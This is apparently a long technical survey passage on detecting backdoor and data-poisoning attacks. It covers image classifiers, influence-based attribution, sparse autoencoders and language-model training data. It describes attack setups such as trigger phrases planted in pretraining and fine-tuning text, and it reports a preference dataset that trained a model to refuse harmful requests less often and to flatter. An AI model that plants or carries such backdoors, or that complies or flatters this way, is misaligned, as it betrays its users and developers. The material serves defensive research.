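Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with values A = 1, B = 1 and C = 2, and A is the one inside the yellow square. The network has two hidden neurons and computes a score for "speed limit":

h₁ = max(0, 3A + B) = 4

h₂ = max(0, B + 0.5C) = 2

score = 2h₁ + h₂ = 10

We now work backwards. Of the 10 points, h₁ supplied 8 and h₂ supplied 2. Three quarters of the input to h₁ came from A and one quarter from B, so A receives 6 of the 8 points and B receives 2. The input to h₂ came equally from B and C, so each receives 1. The heatmap is therefore 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, which again adds up to 10.

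A heatmap takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it requires little computation per image. The programming takes more effort because different types of layer need different versions of the rule.

### From accidental shortcuts to poison

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, adapted an idea from spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. That method groups the heatmaps of many pictures to find the different ways a network recognises a class, and it revealed accidental shortcuts in image data. For example, a network might recognise horses by a watermark that appears on many of the horse photos. The heatmaps of those photos would be bright on the watermark and form their own group.

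In a clean-label backdoor, too, the label is right and the picture contains an extra cue that the network can use. Schulth and colleagues cite a test in which spectral signatures worked well on ordinary backdoors but did little better than random guessing on accidental shortcuts. They therefore expected heatmaps to help with clean-label poison in particular. But because clean-label backdoors resemble accidental shortcuts, a group of unusual heatmaps cannot show whether anyone planted the cue, as with the dogs and the tennis balls.

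### Heatmap clustering

The detector follows the same steps as activation clustering, from training on the suspect dataset to splitting a class in two with k-means, but it clusters heatmaps instead of representations. It computes each example's heatmap from the network's score for that class and keeps only the most relevant pixels, which together account for 99% of the total relevance.

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel would fail if the trigger appeared in a different place in each picture. Schulth and colleagues therefore use the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes formed by the bright pixels. It looks for the matching T between two heatmaps that makes this sum as small as possible:

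Σ (d(i, j) − d′(k, l))² T(i, k) T(j, l)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between pixels i and j in one heatmap, d′(k, l) is the distance between pixels k and l in the other, and T(i, k) is the amount of relevance matched from i to k. Suppose one heatmap has half its relevance on each of two pixels that lie 3 apart. If the other heatmap has the same pattern in the opposite corner, the sum is 0. If its two pixels lie 10 apart instead, the best matching gives 2 × (3 − 10)² × ½ × ½ = 24.5.

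Schulth and colleagues tested the method on German traffic signs, using a small network with about a million weights. In the dirty-label attack, signs for a speed limit of 50 carried a 3×3-pixel sticker and the label "80". The table compares heatmap clustering with activation clustering for different shares of poison in the attacked class. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

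| Poison in the class | Dirty-label: activation clustering | Dirty-label: heatmap clustering | Clean-label: activation clustering | Clean-label: heatmap clustering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 90.8% / 3.3% | 99.9% / 0.0% | 97.2% / 0.0% | 98.7% / 0.0% |
| 15% | 99.3% / 27.5% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 89.2% / 0.0% | 96.7% / 0.0% |
| 10% | 96.2% / 13.8% | 92.9% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 0.0% | 98.2% / 0.0% |
| 5% | 20.7% / 40.1% | 90.8% / 0.1% | 84.2% / 0.1% | 96.3% / 0.0% |
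| 2% | 0.0% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 46.1% | 100.0% / 44.6% | 100.0% / 45.6% |

The dataset has 43 classes, so 5% of an average-sized class is only about 0.1% of the whole dataset. Even at that level of poisoning, heatmap clustering found over 90% of the poison, with almost no false alarms.

At 2%, both methods failed, although the dirty-label attack still succeeded every time. The true positive rates of 0% and 100% in the last row reflect the same failure. In each case, k-means split the class roughly in half, with all the poison in one half. The rate depended only on which half counted as poisoned.

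Activation clustering usually did worse on clean-label attacks than these results suggest. Schulth and colleagues repeated the clean-label experiments ten times at poisoning rates of 33% and 15%, varying the trigger positions and the poisoned images. Activation clustering had average false positive rates of 13% and 17%, respectively. Heatmap clustering had almost no false positives and found over 99% of the poison.

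Heatmaps had less of an advantage when the trigger was faint. With a sticker at a quarter of full strength, heatmap clustering found 74% of the poison and activation clustering found 90%. At an eighth of full strength, the figures were 58% and 74%, though the attack succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Heatmap clustering had fewer false alarms in both experiments. For faint triggers, then, the abstract's claim that heatmap clustering "consistently performs better" holds for false alarms but not for the share of poison found.

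In their experiments, Schulth and colleagues assume that the defender knows which class the attacker chose, and they give no rule for deciding which cluster is poisoned. A defender who didn't know the class would have to split each of the 43 classes in two and judge 86 clusters.

### Computation and inspection

Heatmap clustering needs no verified examples to form the clusters, but it takes much more computation than activation clustering. Most of this goes into the distances. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, and comparing every pair of heatmaps would take

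5,000 × 4,999 / 2 ≈ 12.5 million distances

Comparing every pair of the 5,000 heatmaps in one class would take about 35 hours at a hundredth of a second per comparison. K-means compares each heatmap only with the two cluster centres, which requires 10,000 comparisons per round. Twenty rounds would take about 33 minutes at the same speed, plus the time to recalculate the centres, which are average heatmaps that a program has to search for.

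Larger pictures make each distance slower to compute, because the work grows with the square of the number of pixels kept. A picture 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixels as one 32 pixels wide, so if the detector keeps the same share of pixels, each distance takes about 2,400 times as much work.

Schulth and colleagues suggest running activation clustering first and using heatmaps only if the sizes of its two clusters look suspicious. In their own experiments, when 5% or 15% of the class was dirty-label poison, the smaller activation cluster held 38% to 39% of the class. Chen and colleagues found splits at least as uneven in clean classes, so a size check would probably have missed both attacks. Heatmap clustering found at least 90% of the poison in each attack.

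The possible reduction in human work is much larger. If an inspector needs ten seconds per image, checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 139 hours. If the detector splits each of the ten classes into two clusters and the inspector looks at 20 heatmaps from each cluster, the 400 heatmaps would take about 67 minutes. The inspector could judge a cluster at a glance if every heatmap in it had one bright spot the size of a sticker.

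Inspecting heatmaps from each cluster works only if the poison dominates its cluster. In the dirty-label experiment with 2% poison, the half that contained all the poison was still about 96% clean. A random sample of 20 heatmaps from that half would have a 48% chance of containing no poisoned examples. Schulth and colleagues did not ask anyone to inspect the clusters, so we don't know how well people would judge them.

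### Seven explanation methods put to the test

An inspector also needs heatmaps that highlight the pixels that caused the prediction. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested this with backdoored networks, because the experimenter then knows which pixels those are. They planted backdoors in 36 networks of three designs trained on ImageNet. Half had one backdoor and half had eight, each leading to a different class. The triggers varied in size, colour, shape, texture and position.

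They then applied seven explanation methods to misclassified test pictures that contained a trigger. Four of the methods work backwards through the network, like layer-wise relevance propagation, which they did not include. The other three alter parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. One of these, LIME, hides different combinations of regions, fits a linear formula to the resulting probabilities, and uses the formula's weights as the regions' scores.

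For each heatmap, a program drew a box around the brightest area. Lin, Lee and Celik used four measures:

- **Overlap:** the area shared by this box and the true trigger box, divided by the total area the two cover.
- **Recovery rate:** how often the network classifies the picture correctly after the pixels in the box have their original values back.
- **Recovery difference:** the share of pixels that still differ from the original picture after this repair.
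- **Computing time:** the average time needed to produce a heatmap.

If the trigger is 20 pixels wide and lies inside a box 40 pixels wide, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25, but the repair would still remove the whole trigger. The next table averages the published results over the 18 networks with eight backdoors.

| Method | Average overlap | Average recovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation | 0.42 | 78% |
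| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion sensitivity | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.44 | 82% |
| LIME | 0.34 | 97% |

Lin, Lee and Celik conclude that, of the seven methods, only LIME can reveal the whole trigger. LIME had the highest recovery rate, or shared it, in 14 of these 18 networks, but its overlap of 0.34 was the second lowest. A box that contained the whole trigger would have that overlap if it were about three times as large as the trigger. The recovery rate does not penalise large boxes, since even a box around the entire picture would restore the original. LIME's boxes would still help an inspector, because they usually contained enough of the trigger to explain the mistake.

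In the networks with one backdoor, LIME's recovery rate was 86% to 98% for triggers 20 pixels wide but only 60% to 81% for those 60 pixels wide. Even a small remnant of a trigger could cause the misclassification. Some heatmaps from the other methods were misleading. For example, the heatmap for a picture of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner was brightest on the hay.

LIME, occlusion and feature ablation also take far more computation than the other four, because they run the network on many altered copies of each picture. Feature ablation was the slowest, at more than 75 seconds per picture on one type of network. At that speed, 50,000 pictures would take 43 days on the single graphics processor used in the test.

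These results matter more for the inspector than for the clustering. K-means only requires that poisoned pictures have similar heatmaps, even if those heatmaps are all wrong in the same way. But an inspector who sees a cluster of photos whose heatmaps highlight the hay may conclude that nothing is amiss. Attackers can also manipulate explanations.

### Screening live inputs

Many defences that use heatmaps examine the inputs to a finished model rather than its training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes two such methods for pictures. SentiNet pastes the region that the heatmap highlights most strongly onto other pictures and checks whether the model then misclassifies them too. Februus removes the suspected region and fills the gap with plausible content before the model classifies the picture. Februus depends on the heatmap covering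 enough of the trigger, which often did not happen in the seven-method test. SentiNet's check could also help to judge a cluster of training images, since it tests whether the highlighted region acts as a trigger.

For text, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, score each word by two measures. One is the attention it receives, meaning how heavily the model weighs it when processing the other words. The other is its gradient, or how strongly a small change to the word would affect the prediction:

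score = (attention − average attention) × (gradient / average gradient)

The average attention is always 1, so a word with an attention of 4 and three times the average gradient scores (4 − 1) × 3 = 9, while one with an attention of 1.2 and 0.8 times the average gradient scores 0.16. If the highest score in a sentence exceeds a threshold, the defence changes one or two characters in that word and classifies the altered sentence. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the idea behind this defence. In backdoored versions of the language model BERT, attention concentrated on the trigger words only when the input contained them, and clean models showed no such concentration.

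Das and colleagues tested three attacks on three models and three datasets. The attack success rate was at most 9% in 26 of the 27 combinations and 20% in the remaining one. These attacks used short, rare words as triggers, which suits a score based on a single word. A trigger spread over a sentence's grammar or style might not make any single word stand out.

The defence also uses many verified examples. Das and colleagues reserved 20% of each training set as clean data to set the threshold, or 24,000 news texts for the largest dataset. The threshold flagged 5% of clean sentences with two of the models and 35% with the third. Accuracy usually changed little, because changing one or two characters seldom alters how the model interprets a sentence.

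Explanations of a model's internal features have been less successful. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features that a person may be able to interpret. The model had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". Its active features differed from those of a clean model even on harmless inputs, so the experiment gave no evidence that the autoencoders had found the backdoor.

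*Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes Sensitron, which uses explanations of text models to build attacks. Sensitron does not screen training data or live inputs.

### Recent tests on training data

Two recent methods screen the training set without needing clean data. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) train a model on the suspect images and look for poisoned classes. They then extract the most important part of the trigger and use it to identify the poisoned images. This gives the inspector a picture of the suspected trigger as well as a list of the flagged images.

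Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, cluster explanations of network-traffic records. Each record has 121 features, and a network classifies it as harmless or malicious. The contribution of feature j to the prediction is

φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the feature's value and βⱼ is the slope, or how fast the network's output changes with that feature. In the three-pixel example, the slopes are 6, 3 and 0.5, so the contributions are again 6, 3 and 1. The detector compresses the contributions, clusters them with HDBSCAN and ranks the features by how much their average contribution differs between each smaller cluster and the largest one.

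Høyheim and colleagues put a trigger in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them "harmless". The trigger was a value of 66 for the maximum time-to-live, a feature that limits how far a packet can travel and ranged from 62 to 64 in clean records. They then clustered the records that the network had classified as harmless. One cluster contained only records with the trigger, 3,233 in total, and the main cluster contained three more. Time-to-live topped the ranking, so an analyst could start with one feature instead of reading thousands of records.

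When the trigger used two features, the smaller cluster still contained no clean records, but 430 of the 3,573 triggered records, or 12%, ended up in the main cluster. The clustering was easier than the 1% rate suggests, because about 8% of the clustered records carried the trigger. Because the value 66 never occurred in clean records, counting each feature's values would have exposed it without a neural network. A trigger made from ordinary values in an unusual combination would be a harder test.

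The analyst still has to decide what the odd cluster means, because Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or a genuine correlation. Someone who knows network traffic would find it strange for a classifier to rely on time-to-live alone, but a less experienced analyst might accept it as a useful pattern.

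## Tracing misbehaviour back to training examples

A defender can also start from a wrong output instead of the training set. Suppose the road-sign network is already in use, and someone notices that it classified a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples that caused this error by scoring how much each one contributed to the output.

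The defender no longer has to guess what the poison might do, because the wrong output shows it. But networks also make ordinary mistakes, and an attribution method will rank the training examples whether or not any of them are poisoned. Someone still has to inspect the highest-ranked examples and decide whether they are poisoned.

### Leaving out one example

The most direct test is to remove one training example, retrain the network and see how the loss on the suspicious photo changes:

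influence = loss without the example − loss with all examples

The loss depends on the label assigned to the photo. This need not be the true label, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey of these methods, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Here the defender would use "speed limit", the label the network chose. A training example with positive influence is then one that pushed the network towards the mistake.

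For CIFAR-10, this would mean training 50,000 more networks. Zhao and Wressnegger needed 0.52 hours for ordinary training, and at that rate the 50,000 networks would take about three years.

The test also works badly when many poisoned examples are similar. If 500 training photos show a stop sign with a yellow square, removing one leaves 499, and the network still makes the same mistake. Each photo gets a score near zero, although together they caused the mistake. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the effect of a group of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Datamodels reduce this problem by leaving out many examples at once, but they also require a great deal of retraining.

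### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. It uses gradients. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight in the network changes. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give the formula as

influence = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average training loss as the weights change.

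If a model has only one weight, H is a single number. If the test gradient is 2, the training gradient is 3 and H is 6, the influence is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. If H is 0.5 instead, the influence is 12. The loss is flatter in the second case, so the other examples do less to hold the weight in place and a single example can move it further.

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes far more work than storing it. Larger networks therefore need approximations. The Hessian of a neural network often has no inverse, so the defender must first add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that small changes in this constant changed the scores a lot.

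### TracIn

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Suppose the training program takes one step on a single example, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step. The weights change by −η∇L(train), so the loss on the test photo falls by approximately

η ∇L(train) · ∇L(test)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the network more confident in the test photo's label. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

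influence = Σ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(train) · ∇Lₜ(test)

With 50,000 training images and ten checkpoints, this requires computing 500,000 training gradients, as many as in ten epochs of training, which is a moderate amount of computation for one investigation. Storing the gradients for reuse is harder, because for a network with a million weights they would fill about two terabytes. A defender may therefore prefer to recompute them for each new suspicious output, or to collect several outputs and trace them together.

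TracIn requires checkpoints saved during training, but not examples already confirmed as poisoned. A customer who received only the finished network can still calculate the gradient dot product for the final weights if they have the training data.

### Renormalised influence

Examples that the network fits badly, such as unusual photos and accidentally mislabelled ones, tend to have large gradients, so they can dominate TracIn's ranking. Poisoned examples often have small gradients because networks tend to learn simple triggers early, as the experiments on training loss showed.

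Hammoudeh and Lowd address this in another 2022 paper, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. Renormalised influence divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Suppose a network has two weights and the test gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1:

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Product with test gradient | Cosine |
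|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean outlier | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Poison | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The dot product ranks the clean outlier first. Dividing it by the gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which ranks the poison first because its gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient. But an example with a gradient of (0.003, 0.004) would also have a cosine of 1, even though it barely moves the weights.

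The same scores can help when the defender doesn't know which input the attacker targeted. The defender computes the influence of the training examples on each candidate input and looks for an input on which a small group of examples has unusually high influence. A targeted photo of a stop sign, for example, may depend on a few training photos whose scores are far above the rest, whereas an ordinary one should get moderate support from many. The defender can reuse each training example's gradient for all the candidates, so checking many inputs need not take many times the computation of checking one.

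### How stable the scores are

If the scores change whenever someone retrains the network, they are a poor guide to which examples to remove. Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested whether the scores change, using 1,000 training images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST and about 800 images of the letters A and B from a similar dataset, CoMNIST. They trained the same small network from different random starting weights and compared the scores for 200 test images.

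The table gives the correlation between the scores from two training runs, then the overlap between the most influential tenth of examples in each run. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 10%.

| Method | MNIST: correlation | Overlap | CoMNIST: correlation | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaving out one example | 0.04 | 19% | 0.01 | 12% |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
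| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.78 | 56% | 0.79 | 63% |
| Gradient product, final network | 0.78 | 59% | 0.62 | 63% |
| Gradient cosine, final network | 0.96 | 55% | 0.96 | 35% |

Influence functions are meant to approximate the effect of leaving one example out of training, and researchers often use this leave-one-out test to judge other attribution methods. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that the test gave nearly unrelated scores from one run to the next. They conclude that it is a poor standard for neural networks and propose instead judging attribution methods by how well they find planted poison.

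They also propose averaging each score over a sample of possible states of the network, because the scores from a single training run partly reflect chance. In their poisoning tests, averaged TracIn did best across the two datasets. Averaging also helped influence functions and the two methods that use only the final network, but these worked well on one dataset and failed on the other.

The gradient cosine was among the worst methods at finding poison, although its scores had the highest correlation between runs. Renormalised influence uses the same cosine, so it may also find poison poorly, but this test doesn't show that it would. The test took the cosine only from the final network, whereas renormalised influence can add up cosines from several checkpoints, including early ones at which the network is still learning the trigger. The datasets also had only two classes and at most 1,000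 training images. Averaging over five training runs would take about five times the computation, which is trivial for 1,000 digits but not for a large model.

### Testing groups of examples

*Poison Forensics*, by Shan and colleagues (2022), traces a misclassification to groups of training examples. It clusters the examples by their effect on the network's weights, then makes the network approximately unlearn one cluster at a time. If the misclassification persists without a cluster, the method rules that cluster out. It divides the remaining data again and repeats until it can rule out nothing more.

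Unlearning the whole group avoids the problem with the 500 stop signs, at least if the clustering puts most of them together, because it should change the prediction even though removing one photo would not. Unlike a ranking, the test also shows whether the network still makes the mistake without the suspected examples. Each test takes additional computation, but the defender needs only the input and the wrong output, not verified poisoned examples.

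### Sparse autoencoders

Gradients are unwieldy for large language models, which have billions of weights. Another way to trace an output is to compare the model's activations on the suspicious input with its activations on each training document. Raw activations are hard to compare because a model seems to represent many more properties of a text than a layer has activations, so each activation contributes to several properties.

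A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these properties. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and most of the fᵢ are zero. In a common version, training makes the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |fᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can reproduce x with activities of 3 and 4, but the third can do so alone with an activity of 5. The second term is then 5α instead of 7α, so training favours the single feature.

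To train such an autoencoder, researchers run a trained model on ordinary text and save its activations at one layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), each training run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Larger models need more computation, and each layer needs its own autoencoder.

It is also unclear whether the model uses these features. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) cites experiments in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights scored almost as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on real models. Some features may therefore describe the text more than anything the model learned from it, and so may not show what caused a behaviour.

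### Retrieving 100 poisoned documents

Mack and colleagues built ParityTransformer, a language model with sparse features as part of its design. Before each of its main processing blocks, a bottleneck rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, and the block receives only that combination. Any feature the block responds to must therefore be among the active features.

The model calculates most feature directions from the feature's number in binary, so it doesn't have to learn or store one for each feature. Each entry of a direction is positive or negative depending on whether a certain subset of the binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. This produces tens of thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the features interfere little.

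The retrieval test used a version with about 200 million weights and 12 layers. Mack and colleagues inserted the word pair "deploy" and "confidential" at 1,024 places in the training text and trained the model further on it. Afterwards, the model produced "confidential" in all of the test texts with the trigger and in 5.5% of those without it. The researchers then tried to find the documents responsible:

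1. Mix 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones.
2. Take 120 other documents and insert "deploy" at a random place in each. These are the queries. Use another 120 documents without the insertion as a control.
3. Run all the documents through the model and record the active features.
4. For each query, rank the 12,900 documents by the cosine similarity of their features to the query's.
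5. Count how many of the first 100 documents are poisoned.

A random sample of 100 documents would contain 0.78 poisoned ones on average. (The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.078%, but 100 poisoned documents out of 12,900 is 0.78%.) Mack and colleagues compared the model's built-in features with raw activations and with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. With all three, queries containing the trigger retrieved more poisoned documents than control queries. The built-in features did about as well as the autoencoder features, and did particularly well in later layers such as the tenth. They generally worked better in a model trained on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) than in one trained on 10 billion.

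But Mack and colleagues acknowledge that precision remained low with all three methods. If eight of the first 100 documents were poisoned, that would be about ten times better than chance, but an inspector would still have to read 92 clean documents to find them.

A real defender would also have less information than the researchers did. Each batch of 16 examples used to train the autoencoders included two known to be poisoned and two clean counterparts. Mack and colleagues also tried 16 retrieval settings for each kind of feature and kept the one that worked best at finding the poison in the tenth layer. Someone who doesn't yet know which documents are poisoned couldn't build such batches or choose settings this way. The researchers also did not compare their methods with a plain search for suspicious words, which could be competitive when the trigger is a single word.

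ParityTransformer could save computation. Only 48 features are active at a time, so a developer can build an index of the documents in which each feature occurs. A query's features can then be looked up in the index, which avoids comparing the query with every document. ParityTransformer also removes the need to train autoencoders, which took about 64 hours on a data-centre graphics processor in the study. However, training the 1.3-billion-weight model itself takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability, so it would not be worthwhile for a developer who only wanted to trace poison.

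### Predicting what preference data will teach

Features can also describe a dataset before anyone trains on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Loeffler, Bergen and colleagues, 2026) studies preference data, which developers use late in training to shape how a language model answers. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen one.

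The method runs both responses through the model as it is before this training and uses a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active. It groups features that tend to occur together into clusters, each meant to capture a broader concept. To score a cluster, it counts +1 for each feature active only in the chosen response and −1 for each active only in the rejected one, then averages over all the features in the cluster. For example, if a cluster has four features, three active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, its score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

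The method also groups the examples by the concepts in their responses. For each group, it calculates

difference = average score inside the group − average score outside it

The subtraction matters because chosen responses may activate more features simply by being longer. A large positive difference suggests that training will reinforce the concept in that part of the data. The method keeps only differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the dataset.

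Loeffler and colleagues tested this on an eight-billion-parameter model and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They compared the predicted changes with those they measured after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between feature clusters (an R² of 0.9). For changes that depend on the type of prompt, R² was 0.58.

The method found groups of examples that reward answering harmful requests, and the trained model did become less likely to refuse such requests. The method also found that the data reward flattery in answers to dubious physics questions. As with the birthday-cake pictures, nothing suggests that an attacker planted these examples.

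A backdoor would resemble the prompt-dependent changes, which were harder to predict. Many prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs in Dolci. To find a backdoor, the method would need features that respond to the trigger, and someone would have to notice the relevant group among many others.

Loeffler and colleagues planted traits in the data, mainly to see whether they could suppress them. In one experiment, they changed 5% of the examples so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. They had built their measure of each trait from separate examples written to display it, so a defender would already need to know what to look for. Goodfire, the company behind the research, says in its post *Predictive Data Debugging* that the method also identified the goblin data, but it gives no true or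 false positive rate. A trait that appears in half of all answers is also much easier to notice than a backdoor.

The method needs no verified examples to make its predictions. It turns 260,000 pairs into a ranked list of groups, each described by another language model. This could save a lot of reading, although people still have to judge the groups. It also takes less computation than training the model to see what happens, if a suitable autoencoder already exists.

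Filtering out the examples that seem responsible for a behaviour doesn't always prevent it. When Loeffler and colleagues filtered out examples of one odd kind of fan fiction, training still made the model more inclined to write it. They found a much larger group of similar texts in the data from an earlier training stage. A defender who traces a behaviour to one dataset may therefore need to search the others too.

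Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* starts from a harmful behaviour that appeared in a language model during preference training. It ranks the preference examples, either removes the top 30,000 or swaps their chosen and rejected responses, and then retrains the model. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it can test whether the traced examples contributed to the behaviour without a list of known poisoned examples.

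### Before anyone sees a wrong output

Most of these methods cannot start until the model has misbehaved, and by then an attack may already have succeeded. A defender who has the training data can use the detectors from earlier sections, which work before the model misbehaves. The defender can also search the trained model for a backdoor and trace any they find back to the data.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government research programme that tested two ways to detect trojans in models. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models for which the defender has reference models to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests,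 but it takes much more computation. The report considers the traditional methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs.

The programme's scope did not include identifying poisoned training data, but a defender could use a reconstructed trigger to start tracing it. The defender could add the trigger to an ordinary photo, record the wrong output, and use TracIn or renormalised influence to rank the training examples by their influence on that output. The result would depend on how closely the reconstructed trigger matched the real one, and the pattern might be a natural shortcut rather than a planted trigger.

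A single-target attack has no trigger to reconstruct. The defender could still search the inputs they have for any where the model's output depends on an unusually influential group of training examples, but this will miss a target that isn't among them, such as a photo the defender has never seen.

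## Finding poison in language-model training text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. It usually learns to do this in stages, and an attacker can poison the text used in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining uses a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of example requests and responses to teach the model how to answer users.

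Most of the detectors described so far are for labelled images, and much of what they rely on is missing from text. A detector can search the photos labelled "speed limit" for a few that differ from the rest, but a web page belongs to no fixed class. Disagreement with a clean model is also weaker evidence of poisoning in text. If a clean image model classifies a photo labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign, the label is suspect, but if a clean language model answers the request "Give three tips for staying healthy" with different tips from those in the dataset, both answers may be fine.

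The size of language models is another obstacle, because activation clustering, HARVEY and many other detectors first train a network on the suspect data. Training a large language model is expensive, so a developer would much rather find the poison before training.

Text gives the defender one advantage, because an attacker who wants a model to write a particular harmful sentence will often put that sentence into the training responses, where a detector can look for it.

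### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on either half or twice as many tokens per weight.

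The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 or 500 on models of every size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the increases at the end of training exceeded 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack worked, and their share of the data made little difference. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The training runs in *SilentCall* suggest the same, although those needed at least 750 poisoned examples.

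The finding covers only a few simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, the poisoning rate falls as the corpus grows. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents if clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would then flag 1.55 million clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Nobody could inspect that many by hand, but a developer could perhaps tolerate discarding them all unread.

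The filter could stop this attack by catching 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, because the attack did not work with only 100. An attacker who expected such a filter could add more poisoned documents.

### Comparing responses with another model's

RFTC, a detector for fine-tuning data, looks for poison in the responses instead of searching for triggers in the requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, designed it for attacks that add the same malicious sentence to many responses. It works as follows:

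1. Give each request in the dataset to a second, usually small model and record its response.
2. Split the dataset's response into sentences. For each sentence, calculate the percentage of its pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the second model's response.
3. Treat the example as suspicious if any sentence scores below 10%.
4. Convert the suspicious responses into lists of word weights and cluster them with k-means, using up to ten clusters.
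5. Keep the cluster whose members lie furthest from its centre on average, and discard the others as poison.

Suppose the dataset translates a sentence as "The storm damaged the crops. Visit our shop today", and the second model writes "The storm did damage to the crops". The first sentence has four word pairs, and two of them, "the storm" and "the crops", appear in the second model's translation, so it scores 50%. The second sentence scores 0%, which makes the example suspicious. If the text weren't split into sentences, two of eight pairs would match, and the example would pass with 25%.

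Some clean examples also fail the comparison, because the second model may translate badly or choose different words. The clustering is there to rescue them. It uses a weighting called TF-IDF, which in its simplest form is

weight = (times the word occurs in the response) × ln(number of responses / number containing the word)

In a set of 1,000 suspicious responses, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of ln 1, or 0. If 100 of the responses contain "visit our shop today", each of those words has a weight of about ln 10, or 2.3. These 100 responses share several words with nonzero weight, so they lie close together. Clean responses about crops, elections and football share few such words, so they form a looser cluster.

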